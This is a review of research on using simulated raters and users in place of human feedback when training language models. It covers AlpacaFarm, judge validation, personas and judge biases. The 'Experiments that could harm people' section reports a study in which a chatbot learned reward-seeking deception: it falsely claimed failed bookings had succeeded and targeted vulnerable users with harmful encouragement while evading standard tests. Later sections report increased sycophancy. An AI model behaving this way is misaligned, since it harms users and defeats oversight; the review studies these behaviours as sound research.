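| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
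| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a dataset of ordinary ratings would have shown no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Training on simulated customers helped real participants, which is also good evidence for the simulation.

The researchers assigned the participants a feature to shop for, so a purchase was a success if the product had that feature. The outcome of advice about a career or a marriage is much harder to simulate, because people may disagree about what a good outcome is.

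### Experiments that could harm people

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and some users reward harmful answers. They simulated the users because a trial on real people would be very costly and might be unethical. They would have had to keep releasing a chatbot that might encourage drug use or violence.

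The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Language models also played the users. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. In another, the user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs.

When every simulated user could be won over by harmful answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to give in to temptation.

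The team then made only some of the therapist chatbot's users vulnerable. The vulnerable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged their harmful plans. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

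After training with users of whom 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no differently on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect its harmful behaviour. Adding data from HH-RLHF and a similar safety dataset did little to reduce the behaviour, even when the added data made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking.

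The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable. They also decided that those users would reward harmful encouragement. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit such users if they exist and if something in the conversation reveals their vulnerability. Real people's feedback may be less consistent and their vulnerability harder to detect. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general, but argue that it is plausible for a small minority, which would be enough for a model to learn this behavior.

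Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually gets no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Inherited biases

A model trained on another model's judgments can learn that model's preferences, including ones nobody meant to teach. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) looked for this in brand recommendations. Language models tend to answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one.

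Training Tulu 3 with DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had rated made it 8 percentage points more likely to pick GPT-4o's favourite brand over its own original favourite (90% interval 2 to 14). The training data contained almost no recommendations of these brands, so the model can't have learned much from direct examples. But the 102 models that Parikh tested often recommended the same brands, so the shift could reflect a preference that many models share rather than GPT-4o's influence. Parikh also had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

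Blank and colleagues studied a more serious bias, sycophancy, in Olmo 3. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. This happened 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found much smaller increases in sycophancy from preference training, though they used other models and measures.

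Most of the increase came from the delta learning pairs. Training on those alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. That apparently included a tendency to give in, although the researchers found no example of it in the data.

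The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged caused less than half of the full increase, and in Tulu 3 the rate fell slightly after DPO. The models that write the answers can therefore matter more than the judge. Human raters might not prevent the increase either. Larger models tend to write better answers and also to give in more, so people who choose the better answer would often choose the one from the more sycophantic model.

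### Licences and who decides

Companies that sell access to language models often forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models. Wang and colleagues note that these terms restrict many datasets made with GPT-4, including UltraFeedback, to academic or non-commercial use and create a legal risk for companies that train on them.

NVIDIA took steps to keep HelpSteer2 free of such restrictions. Most of the dataset's prompts came from shared ChatGPT conversations, but the team kept only the users' messages. In multi-turn conversations, it replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from its own model. NVIDIA released the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use. A developer who wants AI ratings can instead use an open model as the judge, as the Olmo 3 team did with Qwen3-32B, if that model's licence permits it.

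Simulated feedback also changes who decides what a good answer is. When one model rates every answer, the data can't reflect differences in judgment between older and younger people, or between countries. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group should rewrite them. They also warn that automating judgments could make decisions about AI behaviour harder to see.

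Researchers who use simulated feedback reply that human ratings aren't transparent either. People can read ten written principles and object to one, but they can't read tens of thousands of labels and work out the overall standard behind them. This is a good argument for written principles, but it doesn't apply to an AI judge that is only asked which answer is better, because its standard isn't written down.

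Human raters also have less influence than the size of a dataset suggests, because developers write the guidelines and may discard many of the judgments. Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgments of trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where mistakes do the most harm.

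## How is a simulated rater built, and what did the AlpacaFarm test show?

At its simplest, a simulated rater is a language model that is given guidelines, a few example judgments and two answers, and told to choose the better answer. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the fullest early test of whether such raters can stand in for people. They wanted researchers who couldn't afford human ratings to be able to compare training methods cheaply, then retrain the best method on human labels. To test this, they paid for 10,000 human comparisons, trained models on both human and simulated labels, and compared the results. The models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the study is still useful because it compared training results as well as individual judgments.

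### The construction of AlpacaFarm's raters

The team gave GPT-4 up to five pairs of answers at once to avoid repeating the guidelines and examples for each pair. It also randomly ordered the two answers in each pair, because simulated raters often favoured whichever came first. ChatGPT was harder to use because it sometimes replied that neither answer was better, although the prompt told it to choose. To prevent this, the team made words such as "neither" less likely, or asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false verdict.

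Human verdicts vary, but a single model given a single prompt reaches much the same verdict every time, so Dubois and colleagues added two kinds of variation. To imitate differences between people, they built a pool of 13 simulated raters, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in their format and number of examples, and two of the GPT-4 raters were told to favour long or short answers. To imitate one person's inconsistency, they flipped 25% of the pool's choices at random, but only in the labels used for training.

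Without flipping, the pool's choice matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time. A flipped label matches the majority only if the original didn't, so the agreement of the training labels was

$$0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25 = 0.575$$

Chance agreement is 50%, so flipping cut the pool's advantage over chance in half, from 15 points to 7.5.

Random flips don't favour either answer. If the pool picks answer A 80% of the time, the flipped labels pick it 65% of the time, so A still wins, but by less. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, and a reward model needs more comparisons to find a smaller gap reliably. The scale of the reward model's scores also affects later training. In reinforcement learning, the team penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and settled on a penalty ten times weaker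 with simulated labels than with human ones. A researcher who chose a method in AlpacaFarm would therefore have to tune it again for human data.

### How the raters compared with people

The human raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The team tested 34 candidates on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers. It later dropped one person who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been careless, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 also makes GPT-4's ratings look closer to human ratings.

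| | People | Pool of 13 | Pool with 25% flipped | One GPT-4 rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority of three people | 66% | 65% | 57.5% (calculated) | 65% (best prompt 68%) |
| Variation between judgments | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Cost of 1,000 comparisons | $300 | $12 | $6 | – |

The flipped labels cost half as much because the team replaced half of all judgments with coin tosses, which it didn't have to pay for. Half of those tosses match what the rater would have said, so 25% of the labels end up reversed.

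The pool of simulated raters agreed with people almost as often as another person did, but people agreed with each other only 66% of the time, which is a low standard. Length also accounts for much of the agreement. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters did so 64% of the time, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have matched people's choices nearly as often as the pool did.

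Dubois and colleagues mainly tested whether AlpacaFarm would rank training methods correctly. All the methods started with LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, after it had been trained to imitate 10,000 example answers. The team trained one version on simulated labels and had simulated raters judge it, then trained another on human labels and had people judge it. The table shows how often each system beat Davinci003 on 805 prompts.

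| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (existing model) | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT (existing model) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration: imitating best-of-*n* answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
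| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 (existing model) | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B (existing model) | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, partly because almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above a LLaMA model not trained to follow instructions. Without the four existing models, the correlation was 0.94 across the remaining six systems. Only four of those six were trained on preference labels, and AlpacaFarm ranked those four in the right order.

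The human and simulated rankings differed in two places. People preferred the model that had imitated 10,000 examples to the one that had imitated 52,000, and they preferred PPO to ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues don't consider either difference a serious error in the simulator. ChatGPT had instructions to keep its answers short, which probably made people choose them less often. Simulated raters also tended to favour answers from the model they ran on, which may be why ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better with them than with people.

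Simulated ratings can rank methods correctly and still get the size of the differences wrong. PPO gained 10 or 11 points over the starting model in both columns. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error.

Human labels cost $3,000 for the training data and $242 for each model evaluated. At the prices in the first table, simulated labels would cost about $60 and $10, respectively.

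### Overoptimization and label noise

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people at least as well as the pool of 13 prompts did and was simpler to maintain, so a researcher choosing a simulated rater by agreement alone would have picked it. But its judgments varied far less than people's. The team measured variation as how often a new judgment differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for the single GPT-4 rater, and 26% for the pool. Flipping raised the pool's rate to 43%, so the training labels were somewhat noisier than people's.

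This difference in consistency changed the results of training. Dubois and colleagues optimized answers against each reward model with PPO, best-of-*n* sampling and expert iteration. With human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell as overoptimization set in. The flipped labels from the pool produced the same rise and fall. With labels from the single GPT-4 rater, win rates didn't fall.

Anyone relying on the GPT-4 rater would have concluded it was safe to keep optimizing. They would also have chosen the wrong method, because the rater ranked best-of-1,024 sampling well ahead of PPO, while people preferred PPO. A simulated rater can therefore match people's judgments on individual items without reproducing what happens when a model is trained on those judgments. A consistent rater's preferences are easier for a reward model to learn, which leaves fewer errors for the language model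 to exploit.

AlpacaFarm also used best-of-*n* sampling to test the effects of variety among raters and random label flips separately. The pool of 13 raters produced no overoptimization without flipped labels. The single GPT-4 rater seemed to produce some with flipped labels, and the effect was strongest when the pool was combined with flipped labels. Random noise therefore mattered much more than variety among raters.

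The pool was also less varied than one would expect from 13 raters. Their judgments clustered by which of the three models they used, so changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model.

The experiment shows that random noise can cause overoptimization, but not that people's inconsistency caused it in the human data. AlpacaFarm tested flipping none, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The figure didn't come from asking people to judge the same pair twice. People also make mistakes in the same direction, as when most of them miss an error in a confident answer. Random flips can't imitate this, because they are just as likely to hurt a confident answer as to help it.

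Later work supports the narrower claim that noisy labels make overoptimization worse. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one language model against a reward model fitted to noisy preferences, and another against a reward model fitted to clean ones. It scored both language models with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. The scores of the model trained on noisy preferences fell late in training, while those of the model trained on clean preferences kept improving. On helpfulness prompts, their win rates were 48.7% for the noisy version and 74.3% for the clean one.

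### Faithful simulation and good training

AlpacaFarm's simulated raters were designed for choosing training methods, but a developer might want to skip human labels and release a model trained on simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues tested this approach by having people judge models trained on human labels and models trained on simulated ones.

| Model | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
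| Best of 16 answers, human labels | 51% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on AlpacaFarm's flipped labels | 43% |

The simulator that better reproduced human training dynamics trained the worse model. Human judges rated its PPO model no better than the model it started from, even though the simulated judges had put PPO 10 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A researcher who wants to know how a method will behave on human data needs realistic noise in the simulated ratings, while a developer who wants a good model from simulated labels should use the most consistent rater available.

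Noise can't be the whole explanation, because human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's and still produced the best model. They must have contained information about what people liked that GPT-4's labels lacked. Some of that advantage may be specific to this experiment, because the judges came from the same small pool of crowdworkers as the training labels, and a model that had learned those workers' tastes would do well with them.

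The study had other limits. Every trained model started from LLaMA 7B, the prompts were simple, with no follow-up turns, and the validation relied on 13 crowdworkers. AlpacaFarm also assumed that the rater was much more capable than the model in training, but a company building the most capable model has no such rater to use.

Higher win rates also don't show that the answers became more accurate. PPO training on human labels raised the average answer length from 278 to 683 characters, and Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models' knowledge improved. When they asked who made Berlin, the PPO model trained on simulated labels falsely wrote that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium".

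### Raters with personas

Flipping labels makes a simulated rater disagree with itself at random. Real people disagree partly because they want different things, and researchers have recently tried to reproduce this by telling a model whose judgment to imitate. They usually do this by adding a persona, a short description of a person, to the prompt.

Personas based on demographics have not worked well. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges predict the choices of individual people from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It also introduced an alternative that infers a persona from a person's past choices. A language model first guesses why the person preferred each answer and discards the explanations that lead it to predict the wrong choice. It then writes a persona from the remaining explanations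 and picks the past choices that best help it predict the person's other choices. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the judge knows about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
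| Inferred persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Examples of a person's past choices were more useful than any description of that person. For this model, adding the persona to the examples didn't help. Personas sometimes helped smaller models, but the margin of error on Chatbot Arena is about four points, so many of the differences there are uncertain. Ryan and colleagues also deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

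*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, similarly reports that persona details explain only a small part of the variation in people's judgments, and that language models' judgments vary less than people's.

Adding more AI raters doesn't restore the missing variety. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, GPT-5's ratings followed the group average more closely than those of 29 of the 36 human participants. Averaging several people's ratings brought them much closer to the group's view, but averaging several AI judges' ratings helped only a little. The researchers suspect that models' errors are less independent of one another than people's are.

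Kirk and colleagues made the most direct comparison between personas and the people they describe. For each returning PRISM participant, they had GPT-4o play a simulated twin based on the person's demographics, values and written wishes for AI behaviour. In one version, the twin ranked the models after reading the person's four conversations, and in the other, after holding conversations of its own.

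| | People | Twins reading the person's conversations | Twins holding their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the person's favourite model | 68.8% (from their own scores) | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the model in first position best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the model in last position best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Guessing would find a person's favourite 25% of the time, so the twins predicted individual tastes better than chance, but not by much. Yet their overall scores for the four models correlated with people's at 0.98 or higher. AlpacaFarm found the same pattern, with moderate agreement on individual pairs but an almost perfect ranking of systems. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average. The twins' strong preference for the first position also cancelled out, because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the models. Both problems would remain for a developer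 trying to tailor a model to one person.

The twins' conversations were also unlike the participants'. The twins favoured general topics such as universal basic income and avoided abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which people raised. An AI grader rated the naturalness of people's messages 7.3 out of 10 and the twins' 2.3. The twins flattered the chatbot far more than people did. The chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply when a real user became more flattering, but less when a twin did. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly basic method, and newer simulators may do better.

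Another option is to predict the split of opinion directly. *Judging with Confidence* trains a model to estimate the probability $p$ that a rater will prefer answer B. In the most successful version, training uses one rater's choice for each pair and a reward of $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if that rater chose B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when $p$ matches the true share of raters who prefer B. If that share is 70%, for example, predicting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 100% gives 0.70. With 50,000 judgments in total, this method worked better with one judgment on each of 50,000 prompts than supervised training did with ten judgments on each of 5,000.

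However, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the ratings in this training data, using a randomly chosen persona for each judgment. The results show that a model can learn to predict a spread of opinion, but the accuracy of that spread depends on the personas, which the other studies give little reason to trust.

### Models trained to act as users

Chatbots are trained to be clear, cooperative and thorough, which makes them poorly suited to imitating users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They used about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset. Given a summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, the model learned to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation.

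An AI-text detector gave real users' messages an average 90% chance of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM's and 3% for GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o had instructions to write like a user. When the chatbot said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked for help, GPT-4o usually stopped acting as the user and supplied an answer. Larger chatbots were not consistently better than smaller ones at playing a user, but the larger version of UserLM beat the smaller one on every measure.

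As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. The team considers the lower score more realistic, but real people didn't attempt the same tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with. UserLM mentioned about 76% of the details in the original task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, though many of those it skipped weren't needed. It also often added demands that weren't part of the task, which could lower the assistant's score. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tries to fix such problems with reinforcement learning that rewards both staying on task and sounding natural. According to the paper, a model can easily improve one at the expense of the other, for example by putting every detail into its first message, which real users rarely do.

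Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training with more realistic simulated users produces better assistants. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The assistant trained with an ordinary chatbot playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which was not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58.1%.

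Suh and colleagues also compared more kinds of simulated user on WildBench, with AI judges.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Chatbot playing a user | 55.4% |
| The same, starting from a real user's first message | 59.9% |
| Chatbot with a persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Personas helped, but less than training on real messages did. A larger, newer chatbot with a persona raised the win rate only to 63.3%, which wasn't a significant improvement. A larger model trained on real messages raised it to 75.0%.

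Here the more faithful simulator trained the better assistant, unlike in AlpacaFarm, but the two studies made different parts of the simulation realistic. AlpacaFarm added human-like noise to the labels, which made the reward less accurate. Suh and colleagues' simulated users only wrote messages, and the same AI judges scored the assistant in every case. More realistic messages gave the assistant better practice without making its reward noisier. A developer could therefore combine realistic users with consistent raters.

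*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines the user and the rater in one model. Before writing each message, the simulator privately records what the user thinks of the last answer and rates it from 1 to 5. The WildChat conversations used for training don't include such ratings, so the simulator learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of how satisfied users were, which it inferred from the conversations.

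The team checked the simulator against 909 conversations that real people had rated. The correlation between its average rating and the person's rating was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size. For chatbots playing users, it was 0.24 to 0.34. On document writing, where quality is more a matter of taste, the simulator's correlation was 0.27 to 0.34. A correlation of 0.40 means that the simulator's ratings account for about 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

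Better ratings made little difference to the assistants trained on them. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench's checklists. It met 41.4% after learning from the new simulator's ratings and 40.5% after learning from a chatbot's. The main benefit was that using the simulator's own ratings took less than half the computation of using a separate AI judge. The team also trained a version of the simulator that recorded only a rating, without the thoughts. Its ratings were slightly closer to Gemini's estimates than the full version's, but its messages were less like a real user's.

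## When can simulated ratings replace human ones?

Researchers usually test a simulated rater, often called a "judge", by having several people rate the same answers, treating the majority's choice as correct, and counting how often the judge matches it. AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement came from this kind of test. The test makes sense when each answer has one right rating that people sometimes miss. But people often disagree because a request was unclear or they want different amounts of detail. More than one rating is then reasonable, and the judge can be marked wrong for giving one that differs from the majority's.

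### When several ratings are reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied what goes wrong in these cases. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where a rater has to pick one option. The alternative is a response set, where a rater marks every option they consider reasonable. Someone who finds a blunt answer borderline could mark both "rude" and "not rude".

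Suppose a developer wants to know which of two judges is better at spotting rude answers, and has 100 answers to test them on:

| Answers | People accept | People pick | Judge A accepts | Judge A picks | Judge B accepts | Judge B picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 polite | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude |
| 40 blunt | Either | Not rude | Either | Rude | Not rude | Not rude |
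| 10 insulting | Rude | Rude | Rude | Rude | Rude | Rude |
| 10 sarcastic | Rude | Rude | Rude | Rude | Not rude | Not rude |

Judge B scores higher on the usual test, because its single choices match people's on 90 answers and Judge A's match on only 60. But Judge A's response sets match people's on every answer, and its single choices differ from theirs only where both options are acceptable. Judge B misses all the sarcasm and doesn't mark the blunt answers as borderline, so its response sets match people's on only 50 answers. If the developer wants to remove every answer that someone could reasonably call rude, Judge A finds all 60 and Judge B finds 10.

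Guerdan and colleagues describe how a recorded rating comes about with a simple formula. For each item,

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who would accept each set of options if they considered the item carefully, so it reflects real differences between people. $E$ adds errors, such as overlooking an option through inattention. $F$ gives the chance that a rater who accepts several options will pick a given one, and $O$ is the resulting split of single choices in the dataset.

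Suppose 30% of raters accept only the label "toxic" for an answer, 30% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept both. If raters must choose one label, three-quarters of the last group choose "not toxic", and nobody makes an error, the dataset will show 40% "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". It would show the same split if 40% of raters accepted only "toxic" and the rest only "not toxic". But 70% of raters accept "toxic" in the first case, compared with 40% in the second. If a developer removes any answer for which at least half of raters accept "toxic", this answer should be removed in the first case and kept in the second. The developer cannot determine which case applies from forced-choice data, however much they collect.

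The formula assumes that everyone rating an item is equally prone to errors and leans the same way when several options are acceptable. Real raters differ in how strict and careful they are.

The researchers tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They picked the best judge by various agreement measures, then checked how well it filtered answers and estimated how common a property was. In the worst case, a judge chosen by the usual approach performed 31% worse than one chosen using response sets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which models judged the fluency of summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by one standard measure of agreement, but the error in its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

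The datasets contained only people's single choices, so the team had to assume how often someone who picked one option would have accepted the other. It tried a range of rates based on how the models behaved. The usual measures led to worse choices of judge as that rate rose, but nobody knows the rate for real raters on these tasks. The 31% therefore shows how large the problem can get under plausible assumptions rather than its typical size.

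The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2-Preference offered no such option. If a task can't be made that clear, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. A developer who already has a large forced-choice dataset can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate $F$. In the group's experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, comparing the judge's full distribution of ratings with people's is better than comparing majority labels.

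### Consistent judges and accurate judges

A judge whose verdict changes from one run to the next can't agree reliably with anyone. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. One task came from MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people compared two chatbots. The two agreement columns show Krippendorff's alpha.

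| Rater | Agreement with itself over three runs | Agreement with people | Matches the majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.239 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.385 | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.426 | 71.9% |
| Another person | Not measured | 0.478 | 82.7% |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of conversations. It still agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another, after correcting for chance. The gap looks wider in the last column, probably because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

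Language models' answers vary between runs because the models choose words partly at random, and developers can turn this randomness off. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on a simpler task, checking whether summaries contradicted their source articles. Qwen3's accuracy was 79.2% without randomness and averaged 79.4% for a single run with it. Taking the majority verdict of three runs with randomness raised accuracy to 80.6%. They conclude that turning off randomness hurts accuracy, but the loss compared with a single run was only 0.2 percentage points. Combining runs was more useful, because a majority verdict can correct an error made in one of them.

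Scoring one answer at a time also leads to inconsistent scores and frequent ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open judge models score the same answers ten times. The most stable models gave their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40–50% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs, although GPT-4 had preferred one of them. A ten-point scale reduced this to 27.1%.

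The team got better results by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probability, as Lee and colleagues did. This removes the variation between runs and breaks most ties. It raised some judges' average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points.

However, a consistent judge can still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with people's. Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3% of answers and had a correlation of 0.340. On average, Llama's scores were 23 points too high and Qwen's were 10 points too high.

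Disagreement between people doesn't explain this result, because the average correlation between the nine raters' scores was 0.967, far higher than in most preference data. The answers came from a very small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and many may have been obviously bad. The experiment shows that consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, but it provides little evidence about how well current judges perform.

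Newer judge models can also mispredict what people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 was given users' personal memories and a rubric about when to use them, yet it predicted their choices only 59.6% of the time. Always picking the answer written without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. Without the rubric, GPT-5.2 chose the personalised answer in 67.2% of pairs, while the users chose it in 45.0%. It apparently treated the use of personal details as a sign of quality, even when the user didn't want them.

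### Bias towards position, length and a judge's own answers

AlpacaFarm's judges often favoured whichever answer came first, but some recent models show almost none of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far their choices departed from an even split between the two positions. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 and the small model Qwen3 8B by 19.2. GPT-5.4 was off by at least 5 points, so using a newer or more capable model doesn't guarantee a low position bias.

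An even split between positions can hide errors on individual pairs. If a judge wrongly favours the first answer in ten pairs and the second in another ten, the measured bias is zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in several languages, also reports how often the verdict depended on the order. On average, its judges, which included older and smaller models, chose whichever answer came first in 18.9% of English comparisons and whichever came second in 2.2%. They were consistent in 60.3% of English comparisons and 73.4% of Urdu ones. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes an overall lean towards one position but can't show which answer the judge would prefer if position didn't matter.

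Length is harder to assess, because people also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict was below 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge with no preference for length could still differ from people who have one, so *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with human raters. GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. A developer needs a judge to match people's preference for length when predicting their votes, but not when measuring accuracy.

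Judges may also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this on medical questions with some of the newest models. It measured bias in two ways, using judges' rankings of the answers and the scores they gave. Positive numbers mean a judge favoured its own answers.

| Judge | Bias in rankings | Bias in scores | Own answer beats competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
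| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | -0.09 | 59.8% |

The last column is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above almost every competitor, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses the same problem for models from one company, which may favour one another's answers or may actually write better ones. The two bias measures also give different results, with GPT-5.6 Sol the most biased in rankings and Gemini 3.7 Flash the most biased in scores. A developer comparing several models should therefore avoid using any of them as the only judge.

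### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures shows whether a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test based on whether a project would lose much by using the model instead of hiring one more person.

The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. Researchers set one rater aside and check, for each item, whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining raters. "Closer" means matching more of their choices if the task is to choose an option, or giving a score nearer to theirs if the task is to score. Researchers calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and vice versa, so ties count for both. They repeat this for every rater.

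The judge beats a rater if

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

and the difference is statistically significant. The two $\rho$ values are the shares just described, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model would replace an expert, 0.15 for a trained rater and 0.1 for a crowdworker. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once.

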